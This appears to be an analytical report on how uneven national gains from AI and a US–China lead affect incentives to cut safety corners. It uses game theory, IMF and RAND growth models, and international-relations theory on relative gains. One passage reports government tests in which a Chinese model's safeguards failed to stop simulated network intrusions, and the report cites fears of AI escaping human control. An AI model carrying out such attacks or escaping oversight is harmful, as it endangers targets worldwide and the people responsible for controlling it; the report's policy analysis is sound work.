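# How Uneven National Gains from AI Affect the Incentive to Cut Safety Corners

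## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence may enrich some countries far more than others, and the first country to build it may gain far more than the second. Many writers on AI policy worry that this prospect gives governments a reason to hurry, and that they will neglect safety as a result. The worry is mainly about the United States and China, because nearly all of the most capable AI models are developed there.

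Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most human cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Some people believe that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the world. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that this belief may set off intense competition between the United States and China, which risks a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and regulation. They oppose racing because they think the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and all of humanity could lose control of the resulting AI. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

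In this report, a race is a contest in which each side's reward depends on finishing before the other, so each speeds up in case the other does. Cutting safety corners means skipping or scaling back tests, safeguards or safety research to move faster or spend less.

### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument has six steps.

1. The gains from AI will be uneven between countries.
2. An early lead will last. A country that comes second cannot simply catch up a few months later and collect the same gains.
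3. States care about the difference, either because second place leaves them with less or because they mind a rival having more.
4. Safety slows a country down. It costs speed, money or performance, and the name for that price is the safety cost.
5. Much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people outside the country that built it.
6. States therefore race, and spend too little on safety.

The last step is the conclusion, where "too little" means less spending on safety than both governments would choose if each could count on the other to do the same. A government that spends little on safety because it judges the danger to be small may be wrong, but that is not the behavior the argument predicts.

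The argument depends on each of its first five steps. If a lead fades within months, the country that comes second is at a disadvantage only for those months. If safe systems also work best, even a country in a hurry has a strong reason to make its systems safe. And if all the harm stays at home, a government that cuts corners bears the full consequences of its decision, though it might still take the risk.

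### Three kinds of unevenness

People who say that AI will be "uneven" can mean at least three things.

Countries expect different gains from AI. A country with a large software industry, cheap power and many data centres may expect large gains, while a country of small farms with an unreliable grid may expect much smaller ones. This difference would exist even without a race to develop AI, because it depends on what each economy can do with the technology, whoever invents it.

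The payoff gap is the difference between what a country expects to gain from reaching an advanced AI system first and what it expects to gain from reaching it second. Suppose a country values first place at 10 points and second place at 2, so its payoff gap is 8. If it valued second place at 9 instead, the gap would be 1, and it would have little reason to hurry even though it still valued first place at 10.

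The capability gap is how far one country is ahead of another in the ability to build advanced AI. If the best Chinese model today can do what the best American model could do seven months ago, the capability gap is seven months. The country ahead is the leader and the country behind is the laggard.

These quantities can vary independently. Two countries may be level in capability and face an enormous payoff gap, like two firms about to file for the same patent. Or one country may be years ahead but face a small payoff gap because its rival can later buy the technology for a modest price. A poor country may expect little from AI and have no chance of building it first, in which case its low expectations have no bearing on racing. The argument depends mostly on the payoff gap, while the capability gap determines who has a realistic chance of closing it.

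### A small game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, here two governments, A and B, and each player has a set of options. Payoffs are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, countries A and B each either take care or cut corners. The country that arrives first gets 10 points and the other gets 2, so the payoff gap is 8. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of arriving first and gets 6 points on average. If only one cuts corners, it is certain to arrive first. Cutting corners also brings expected harm, which each country suffers in full, whoever caused it. That harm is 3 points to each country if one cuts corners and 5 points to each if both do. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

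| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A cuts corners** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the option that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If B takes care, A gets 6 by taking care and 7 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets −1 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners. A's best reply is therefore to cut corners in either case, and so is B's, because the game is symmetrical. If both cut corners, they get 1 point each, whereas they would get 6 each if both took care.

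A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has exactly one, in which both countries cut corners. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both prefer the outcome where neither cuts corners to the one where both do.

Cutting corners raises A's chance of arriving first by one half, from an even chance to certainty if B is careful, or from zero to an even chance if B is not. The gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs is 8 points, so the higher chance is worth 4 points to A. A's own share of the extra harm is 3 points in one case and 2 in the other, so A cuts corners. If the winner instead got 7 points and the loser 5, cutting corners would gain A only 1 point, and both countries would take care. A race model from RAND, an American research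 organisation, covers this trade-off in much more detail.

The game changes again if the danger is greater. In this version, the prizes are again 10 and 2, but the first country to cut corners causes 5 points of harm to each side instead of 3. The second still adds 2, for a total of 7. The second may add less harm than the first because one unsafe system may be enough to cause a disaster.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
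|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 5, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B takes care, A now does better to take care too, scoring 6 points rather than 5. If B cuts corners, A does better to cut corners too, scoring −1 rather than −3. There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides take care and one in which both cut corners. This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to take care only if the other does. The best-known example is the stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag together but each is tempted to chase a hare if the others seem likely to leave.

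Diplomats would need a different kind of agreement in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government would break a promise of restraint even if it were certain its rival would keep its own, so an agreement needs penalties or some change in the prizes. In the coordination game, good evidence that the rival is being careful is enough for a government to keep its promise.

### Shared risk as an externality

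In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Factory smoke is the standard example. The owner considers the price of coal but not the smoke's harm to the neighbours, and so burns more coal than the owner and the neighbours would choose together.

Shared risk is harm from an unsafe system that falls on all countries, whoever built it, and it works in much the same way. In the first table, when country A alone cuts corners, its payoff rises from 6 points to 7 and B's falls from 6 to −1. The two prizes still total 12 points, but 4 points have moved from B's prize to A's. Each country also suffers 3 points of harm, and A counts only its own. Countries outside the race would be harmed too, but the table doesn't include them.

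A factory owner can avoid the smoke by living upwind, but an AI that escaped human control, the loss that Rendall and colleagues fear most, would endanger its builder along with everyone else. The builder therefore has some selfish reason to be careful, and the argument requires only that this reason be too weak to ensure enough care. Other AI accidents fall mostly on one country. If a diagnostic system in a country's own hospitals is faulty, for example, it mostly hurts that country's patients, and their government has the full incentive to fix it.

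A recent test gives some idea of how harm can cross a border. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it on their own machines. As UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems. It completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, although that network had no active defenders. Someone who used the model this way could pick a victim in any country. (The institutes switched off the safeguards of the American models for the same tests, so the result does not rank the two countries by how careful they are.)

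### Who is ahead in December 2026

American companies lead on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a column by a Chinese AI entrepreneur on why American models have pulled ahead again, gives the latest scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon have 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47.

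Part of that wide margin comes from a new version of the test. In late October Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks and more questions that it keeps private. On the previous version, according to 祁, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed the earlier Kimi K3 third, and Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. The government institutes' tests of Kimi K3 a week later gave quite different results. On the simulated break-in, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

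The gap is easier to interpret in months than in points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Its data for that comparison stop at the end of 2025. In April 2026 the American testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another leading Chinese developer, about eight months behind. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, and at least four. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a lag of up to nine months.

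Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) disagrees, stating that the gap has "effectively closed". It relies on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A summary from Fudan University puts the American lead there at 2.7% in March 2026. Arena uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and the top American model was rated about 1,500, so 2.7% is roughly 40 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 40-point lead wins about 56 of every 100 comparisons. Voters may well find the two models hard to tell apart on everyday answers even if the models differ greatly on long engineering tasks or cyberattacks.

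The lag for publicly available models is probably best summarized as four to nine months. How much it matters depends on the pace of progress. TheZvi remarked in July that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each month.

### Companies do most of the building

So far the players have been governments, but companies build nearly all of these models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. According to DW (2026), the American firms have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier.

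A company and its government can have different stakes in the same race. The company cares about its revenue and investors, and its closest rival may be in the same city. If OpenAI beats Anthropic to a new system, one firm may make a fortune and the other may lose one, while the United States gains about as much either way. The payoff gap is then large for the companies and close to zero for the country. The companies' gap alone could lead them to cut corners, even if China had no AI industry, so a careless release by an American firm is weak evidence that the American government is racing.

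Governments cut corners less directly. They can decline to write a safety rule, waive a review or fund faster development. They can also slow a rival, as the United States does by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Unlike a company, a government can impose the same safety rule on all the firms in its territory. Such a rule would stop domestic rivals from undercutting one another on safety, but it would not bind firms abroad. The payoff gap between countries matters here because a government that expects to lose a great deal by coming second has a reason not to impose such a rule on its own companies.

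## How unevenly countries are expected to gain, and whether a lead lasts

How much a country would lose by coming second depends on how much AI is worth and how long the winner can keep the gains to itself. Economists' estimates of both vary enormously. In a model from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), AI adds about two percentage points more to American output than to Chinese output over ten years. In a RAND model of two rival blocs, the leader ends up at least a hundred times richer than the follower in about half of the simulations.

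The IMF economists and the RAND economist disagree mostly because they started from different assumptions about AI. The IMF economists treated it as a productivity tool that every country can obtain. The RAND economist imagined AI that can do any worker's job, and asked what would happen if one side had it first.

### The IMF's estimates

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise output in the United States, China and six groups of other countries, using three inputs for each region.

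- Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. A job counts if its score on an index of that overlap is above the median.
- Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, the EU and Switzerland 0.68 and China 0.64.
- Access means the availability of chips, data and computing power. It is 1 for a region with no restrictions and 0.5 for a region that faces them.

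The economists multiplied the three factors to get each region's productivity boost relative to a benchmark country. In industries that mostly serve customers at home, such as shops, schools, hospitals and construction, 67% of workers in the United States and 43% in China have highly exposed jobs. Multiplying these shares by preparedness gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.28 for China, so China's boost in these industries is a little over half the American one.

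The size of the American boost is very uncertain. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, because he thinks firms will find it profitable to automate only 4.6% of tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 6.8%, assuming that AI affects 60% of tasks and that half of those are worth automating. Cerutti and colleagues ran a low case of 1.5% and a high case of 4.3%. They put both into the IMF's model of the world economy, in which firms respond to higher productivity by investing more, so output rises by more than productivity does. The table gives the extra output after ten years.

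| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

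Cerutti and colleagues' best-known finding is that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones. This roughly holds for the United States, which gains exactly twice as much as the low-income group and about two and a half times as much as the rest of the world, a group of mostly poor countries. Europe gains only about 1.6 times as much as the low-income group.

The expected gains of the United States and China differ by 1.9 percentage points in the high case and 0.6 in the low case. Even the larger difference is less than 0.2 points of growth a year. In the data behind the model, China's economy is about 67% the size of the American one. If nothing else changed, the high case would lower that to about 66%.

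China does worse mainly because it has more factories and fewer offices. The economists warn that their measure, which counts exposed jobs, may understate how much AI will help a country with many industrial robots.

The main scenario gives every region full access to AI, no matter who invented it. The figures in the table would therefore be the same if a Chinese laboratory had built the best system first, so they don't measure a payoff gap.

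In a second scenario, Cerutti and colleagues assume that low-income countries and emerging economies other than China get only limited access to AI. This halves their productivity boost and lowers their output by around one percentage point on average. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. But China keeps full access in this scenario too, so it gives no estimate of what China would lose if the United States shut it out. In a third scenario, emerging and low-income countries raise their preparedness to match the best in their group, and the differences in gains shrink but do not disappear.

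The model probably understates what the inventor's country earns. It doesn't include foreign ownership, so it leaves out any profits that an AI company's overseas subsidiaries send home.

The IMF's work in 2026 has not changed these estimates much. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), which IMF staff wrote for a meeting of EU finance ministers in Dublin in September, puts Europe's productivity gain at a total of around 1% over five years. That restates an estimate from 2025, and the paper takes its global figures from Cerutti and colleagues, so it adds little independent support. It does add a warning that uneven gains could raise the risk of conflict between countries.

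*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic view from an IMF workshop in December 2025, where participants discussed "winner-take-most" dynamics. Frontier AI needs enormous spending on computing and data, so a few firms may dominate it, and the profits would go disproportionately to the countries where those firms are based. Participants thought the United States was especially well placed because the major AI providers are there. These are the participants' opinions, and the note has no new growth estimates to support them.

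### Where the chips, the money and the users are

The resources needed to build AI are much more concentrated than the gains in the IMF's table. According to Cerutti and colleagues, China, the United States and US partners have extensive chip manufacturing, large data centres and plentiful data, while many emerging and low-income countries have little of any of these. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of its work on AI, describes a growing dependence on "a few frontier models" and concentrated computing power that many economies cannot match.

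Spending on AI is large. In *The transformative power of AI* (2025), Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, put global corporate investment in AI at $252 billion over a year. Spending on cloud infrastructure, which covers more than AI, was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or a few tenths of a percent of world output.

Building AI has already affected growth figures. The IMF estimated that technology spending added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised American growth in the first three quarters of 2025 (Prothom Alo, *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks*). Its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, contrasted this with other advanced economies. In August 2026 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that those in the AI supply chain were among the first to benefit and that the risk of falling behind was "most profound" in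 developing economies (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026).

These early gains come from selling chips and building data centres. A parts supplier would receive them even if it had no AI laboratory of its own, and they would end if construction stopped.

The opportunity to use AI is spread more widely. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to it, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The United States produces about 32% of world output in the industries that Cerutti and colleagues class as AI-intensive, such as finance, computing, telecoms and pharmaceuticals, and China produces about 16%. (Both shares are calculated from the IMF's data on the sizes of economies and sectors.) The United States therefore has about twice China's output in industries where AI could be useful, but it is far from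 having a monopoly.

Actual gains from using AI were hard to find at the end of 2025. Lagarde said AI's aggregate impact was "still barely visible in the data". The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* listed faster productivity gains from AI as a possible upside to its forecast, and a reassessment of expectations about those gains as a risk.

### How a lead could feed on itself

The IMF's figures would badly understate the stakes if an early lead grew by itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), sets out the conditions under which it would. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself, so that the economic gap keeps widening and the country behind cannot close it with any policy within its means.

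Sytsma follows four gaps between two blocs.

- The technology gap is the difference in how capable their AI systems are.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use AI.
- The hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centres and power.
- The capital gap is the difference in everything else that workers or AI need to produce things, such as buildings and machines.

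He measures the gaps as logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two sides are level and a gap of about 0.7 means that one has twice as much as the other. The income gap is then a weighted sum:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Hardware limits how much AI a country can run, although it isn't part of the sum. If the leader wants to use more AI than its chips allow, the deployment gap can't grow much faster than the hardware gap.

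The leader starts three months to two years ahead, but this lead fades. After that, the outcome depends on whether the forces that close the gaps are stronger than those that widen them. Sytsma finds three ways the widening forces can be stronger.

The first is self-improving AI. Normally a technology gap shrinks because the side that is behind copies the leader. But if AI can do AI research, the side with better AI also improves its AI faster. If that effect outweighs copying, the gap grows exponentially. People who study AI call an extreme version of this an intelligence explosion.

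The second route is learning from deployment, which Sytsma calls a flywheel. A country with better AI uses more of it, and using it produces data and experience that make it better still. This can work even when the laggard is copying the leader all the time. Four rates decide the matter:

- β is how fast a deployment gap widens the technology gap.
- ρ is how fast a technology gap widens the deployment gap.
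- c is how fast copying closes the technology gap.
- s is how fast the deployment gap closes as the laggard catches up in using AI.

Suppose the technology gap is 1. It widens the deployment gap by ρ a year, while catching up removes a fraction s of whatever deployment gap there is, so the deployment gap settles at ρ/s. A deployment gap of that size adds β × ρ/s to the technology gap each year, and copying takes away c. The lead therefore grows if β × ρ/s is greater than c, which is the same as

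β × ρ > c × s

The lead grows by itself if the product of the two effects that feed each other, β and ρ, is larger than the product of the two rates at which the gaps close. (Sytsma writes the closing rates as negative numbers, which gives the same product.) In one of his examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both closing rates are 0.2. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the leader pulls away. In another, where AI progress has stalled, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both closing rates are 0.25. The products are 0.005 and 0.0625, so the laggard catches up.

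The third route, reinvestment in hardware, matters when chips are scarce. A shortage holds the leader back at first, but the leader is richer and can buy more chips. It uses them to run more AI, learns from doing so, and spends some of the income on more chips. The laggard has less income to invest and may never get enough hardware to catch up.

When hardware is plentiful, slow investment in ordinary capital delays the point at which a technological lead becomes a lead in income, but doesn't prevent it.

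### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the real values of most of these rates, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. He chose a range for each input and treated every value in it as equally likely. He divided 4,000 runs of 20 years each among four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital investment.

In about 21% of the runs, the system was stable and the lead would fade. In another 28%, it was unstable but the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader was at least 100 times richer by then. A country that started level with its rival would have to grow roughly 26 percentage points faster every year to get that far ahead.

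A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached that gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. With slow investment, the figures were 39% and 58%. The share of stable runs stayed between 20% and 24%. So in this model, the length of the head start affects how far apart the two sides end up within 20 years but has almost no effect on whether they diverge.

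Reading these shares as probabilities would be a mistake, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, and on one range most of all. For the net effect of self-improvement and copying, Sytsma drew numbers from −0.30 to 0.50. Above zero, self-improvement outweighs copying, and the leader in the model always pulls away. About 62% of the range is above zero, so the choice of this range alone settled more than three-quarters of the possible cases of divergence.

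Of the 2,024 runs that produced a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI. Eighty came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two from the deployment flywheel, since a country that is rapidly expanding its use of AI soon runs short of chips. An even draw should give about 2,500 runs with self-improvement and 1,500 without, so roughly 78% of the runs with self-improvement reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without. The 5% figure is more relevant for anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development faster than rivals can copy it.

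The top of the range, 0.50, is based on guesses. Sytsma took an estimate that software progress doubles AI's effective computing power every six months, and assumed that automated research would make that progress four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite copying. If the leader kept a tenth instead of a quarter, the top of the range would fall to about 0.2.

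Sytsma acknowledges that the model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so output can keep growing even if the human workforce does not. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, although deployment has a weaker effect on income while human workers remain important. He also assumes that AI never escapes control, that nobody misuses it and that it always pursues its operators' goals. The hundredfold gap therefore depends on the winner's AI working as intended, and the model leaves out any losses from building it carelessly.

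The model also leaves out ordinary trade between the blocs. If the leader sold its AI products abroad, both sides might gain and the laggard might feel less need to build its own. Copying in the model also doesn't speed up as the gap widens, though there would be more to copy. If it did, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

### What the laggard can do about it

Sytsma also tested whether a laggard could avoid a hundredfold gap. He took the runs that ended in one, went back to when the leader first became five times richer, and let the laggard respond.

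One response, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access to platforms. The table shows how often each response prevented the hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
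|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If AI improves itself, even the strongest denial usually fails, causing a delay of only about a year. Strong denial does better if it starts earlier, working about a quarter of the time. Without self-improvement, denial is much more effective because cutting the supply of chips breaks the loop that drives the leader ahead.

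These numbers may overstate the laggard's prospects. The simulation simply changes the leader's growth rates, and it is hard to see how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could force that rival to accept tight limits on chips. The laggard would need to control part of the supply chain, or have allies who do.

The results could also encourage the behaviour people worry about in races. If a government believes that a lead past a certain size is nearly impossible to reverse, it has a reason to act early, on weak evidence, and to treat a rival's small lead as an emergency.

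### Why a lead might not last

Copying has limited most technological leads in the past. Sytsma takes about 15% a year as a central estimate, based on studies of how quickly research loses its value. At that rate, a technology gap would halve in four or five years if nothing else affected it. AI models may be easier to copy than most inventions. Cerutti and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model at reportedly much lower cost and with fewer powerful chips, despite American export controls. They conclude that countries with poor access to hardware may still be able to leap ahead.

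DeepSeek also published its model's weights. A firm in Brazil or Kenya can download and adapt an open-weight model without paying to train one from scratch. The firm's technology is then only as far behind as the best open model is behind the best closed one, whichever country is ahead.

Open weights do less to narrow the other gaps. Serving a model to a billion users takes many chips, and according to Sytsma's sources, a data centre takes 1 to 5.5 years to build and a chip factory up to 6.5. Deployment also takes time. Smartphones, which Sytsma uses as a guide, took four years to spread from 10% of people to 50%. A lagging country could have a model nearly as good as the leader's and still need years to deploy it widely.

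Countries can gain from AI without developing it. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using certain frontier models has fallen by over 99%. When prices fall that far, much of the benefit goes to customers, many of them abroad. The internet grew out of an American military project, but studies cited by Cerutti and colleagues attribute roughly 30–50% of the growth in output per worker across advanced economies in the 1990s and early 2000s to technologies associated with it. Kenya did not invent the mobile phone, but it used the technology to build M-Pesa, a phone payment service that reached people who had never had a bank branch nearby.

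Countries still have to put the technology to use, and some are slow to do so. In August 2026, Lagarde warned that Europe could "miss the AI train" if it did not overcome the fragmentation of its single market (Vasques and Bertuzzi, 2026, *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU*). Winning a race to AGI would not remove this internal obstacle.

The more serious objection to the case for diffusion is that the leader can stop selling. Europe gets its most advanced AI from American and Chinese companies, and its costs could rise sharply if it lost access to the leading foreign models, according to *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy*. The paper adds that individual European firms have little reason to pay for a home-grown alternative, even though Europe as a whole might benefit from one in a crisis. Second place is comfortable as long as the leader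 keeps selling, but a government that doubts this will continue faces a larger payoff gap between first and second place than the trade figures suggest.

### The lead so far

China's lag behind the United States in AI averaged seven months up to 2025 and is probably still between four and nine. This steady lag fits neither theory well. If copying were outpacing new advances, the lag should have shrunk towards zero, and if the American lead were compounding, the lag should by now be getting longer. American laboratories are probably producing new advances about as fast as Chinese ones absorb the old.

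If each month now brings more progress, as TheZvi remarked, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in time stays the same. A steady lag is decent evidence that copying still works, but weaker evidence that the technology gap is stable.

For an economy that uses AI only in the ways the IMF's model describes, a seven-month delay matters very little. China's output gain in the high case is 3.5% over ten years. If that gain builds up evenly and second place means getting everything seven months late, China is missing about 0.2% of its output at any given time, and no sensible government would take a serious risk with safety for that amount.

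Investors do not seem to expect explosive growth from AI either. Barhoumi and colleagues explain that real interest rates should rise in advance if markets foresaw such growth, and they found little sign of this. They also note that automated research could run into diminishing returns or be held up by the need to check its results, so self-improvement need not be explosive.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the premise that countries will gain unequally from AI, though the estimated difference between the United States and China is small. The lead has lasted for three years, but there is no good evidence yet that it compounds.

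The economic data so far can do little to settle whether AI will become self-improving. In Sytsma's illustrative runs, a contest that ends in parity and one that ends in an explosion follow the same path while the initial head start lasts, and separate only afterwards. A government that expects AI to spread as computers did would put the payoff gap at perhaps a fraction of a percent of output, while one that expects an intelligence explosion would see a gap so large that its exact size hardly matters. The seven-month lag is consistent with both expectations, so it gives neither government a reason to change its view.

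## Why a country might care what its rival gains

A government can want to come first without caring how its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which a country gets 1 point if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the winner's advantage. If W is 0.8, the loser gets 0.2 points and would have preferred to win only because it would have received the full point.

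If AI spreads as the IMF economists assume, though, W could be tiny. Both countries would get richer, and the loser would gain nearly as much as the winner. A government that cared only about its own gains would then have little reason to race, but one that minded its rival getting richer might race anyway.

### Putting rivalry into the sums

A country's absolute gain is how much it gains, and its relative gain is how much more it gains than a rival. If AI adds 5% to one country's output and 3% to another's, both have an absolute gain, but only the first has a relative gain.

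Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express concern for relative gains as a utility function, which is a formula for how much a country values an outcome:

utility = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The Greek letter ψ (psi) is the rivalry coefficient. At 0, a government ignores its rival. At 1, a gain for the rival hurts it as much as an equal gain of its own helps. (The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has a similar quantity called enmity.)

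Catalini and colleagues conclude from this formula that competing countries will cut safety to the bare minimum, as long as safety work slows the growth of capability. The formula gives the same result even when the rivalry coefficient, ψ, is 0. Safety has no value of its own in the formula, so a government with no concern for its rival's gains would still cut it to the minimum to get the most capable AI.

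Rivalry has a clearer effect once the harm from accidents counts too. It increases the value a country places on winning and reduces the weight it gives to a shared accident. In the earlier game, the winner gets 7 points and the loser 5, so both countries take care. If each government subtracts ψ times the other's points from its own, the payoff gap grows from 2 to 2 × (1 + ψ), because winning also leaves the rival with 2 fewer points. An accident that costs each side 3 points counts as a loss of only 3 × (1 − ψ), because the rival loses 3 points as well.

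| Rivalry coefficient | What each government does |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Takes care, whatever the other does |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Takes care only if the other does (a coordination game) |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Cuts corners, whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma) |

At exactly 1, a disaster that hurt both countries equally would not count as a loss. No government is likely to be quite that hostile.

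### Grieco: a partner today may attack tomorrow

Political scientists argued around 1990 about whether states care what their rivals gain. They agreed that states live in anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above them. Since nobody can force a state to keep its promises, liberal institutionalists thought cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation, and that international institutions could reduce it.

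In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) replied that they had overlooked a worse problem. Under anarchy, nobody can stop one state from attacking another. A state's survival therefore depends on how strong it is compared with others, and a partner that gains more from a deal may later use its extra strength against it. So a state may refuse a deal that would make it richer, even if it is sure the partner will keep every promise.

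Grieco wrote this as a formula too:

utility = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

Here k is the state's sensitivity to gaps. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. His formula ranks outcomes in the same order as the formula with ψ if ψ = k/(1 + k). For example, k = 1 corresponds to ψ = 1/2.

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) uses an example to show that the formula is milder than Grieco's own description of how states behave. Suppose a deal gives a state 25 units and its partner 60, and k is 0.7. The state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is above zero, so it accepts a deal that gives its partner more than twice as much. It would refuse only if k were above about 0.71.

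Lieshout also objected that a state has to compare a deal with what would happen without one. A state may hate that its ally will gain more from an alliance, but still join because it could not survive a common enemy alone. By the same reasoning, a government could sensibly sign an AI safety agreement that left its rival slightly ahead if it thought the alternative was a race likely to end in disaster for both.

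### Powell: it depends on whether force pays

Grieco assumed that the fear of a partner's gains is part of a state's preferences. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, showed that the same fear can arise among states that care only about their own wealth, if their circumstances make a rival's gains dangerous.

Suppose a trade deal gives country A 3 points and country B 6 (the numbers are invented). B could then use its advantage to seize 5 points from A by force. If B loses only 1 point by fighting, it attacks, and A ends up with −2. A should have refused the deal, even though it never cared about B's wealth for its own sake. But if B would lose 7 points by fighting, it has no reason to attack, so A keeps its 3 points and can ignore B's larger gain.

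So a state's concern for relative gains depends on whether it can turn gains into force and use that force without unacceptable losses. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), draws on a later article by Powell to argue that researchers should explain how much states care about relative gains rather than assume they care a lot. The same applies to ψ, which Catalini and colleagues assume is above zero. On Powell's account, it would rise and fall with the danger of war.

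### Snidal: two is the worst number

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted for the sake of argument that states seek relative gains and asked how much cooperation this would prevent. He found that pursuing relative gains is a real obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much weaker one among several.

For example, suppose a deal gives A 3 points and B 4, and A judges its position by subtracting the average gain of all other states from its own. If A and B are the only states, A falls behind by 1 point and refuses. If there are five states and the other three gain nothing, the others' average gain is 4 ÷ 4, or 1 point. A then comes out 2 points ahead and signs, since refusing would give up its chance to pull ahead of those three.

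Snidal also found that relative concerns matter much less when the game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. The example with prizes of 7 and 5 fits this finding, since a rivalry coefficient below a third changes nothing.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to care about gaps in gains.

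### Can gains from AI become military power?

Powell's condition is the more important one for the United States and China, and whether it holds depends on which gains from AI one considers.

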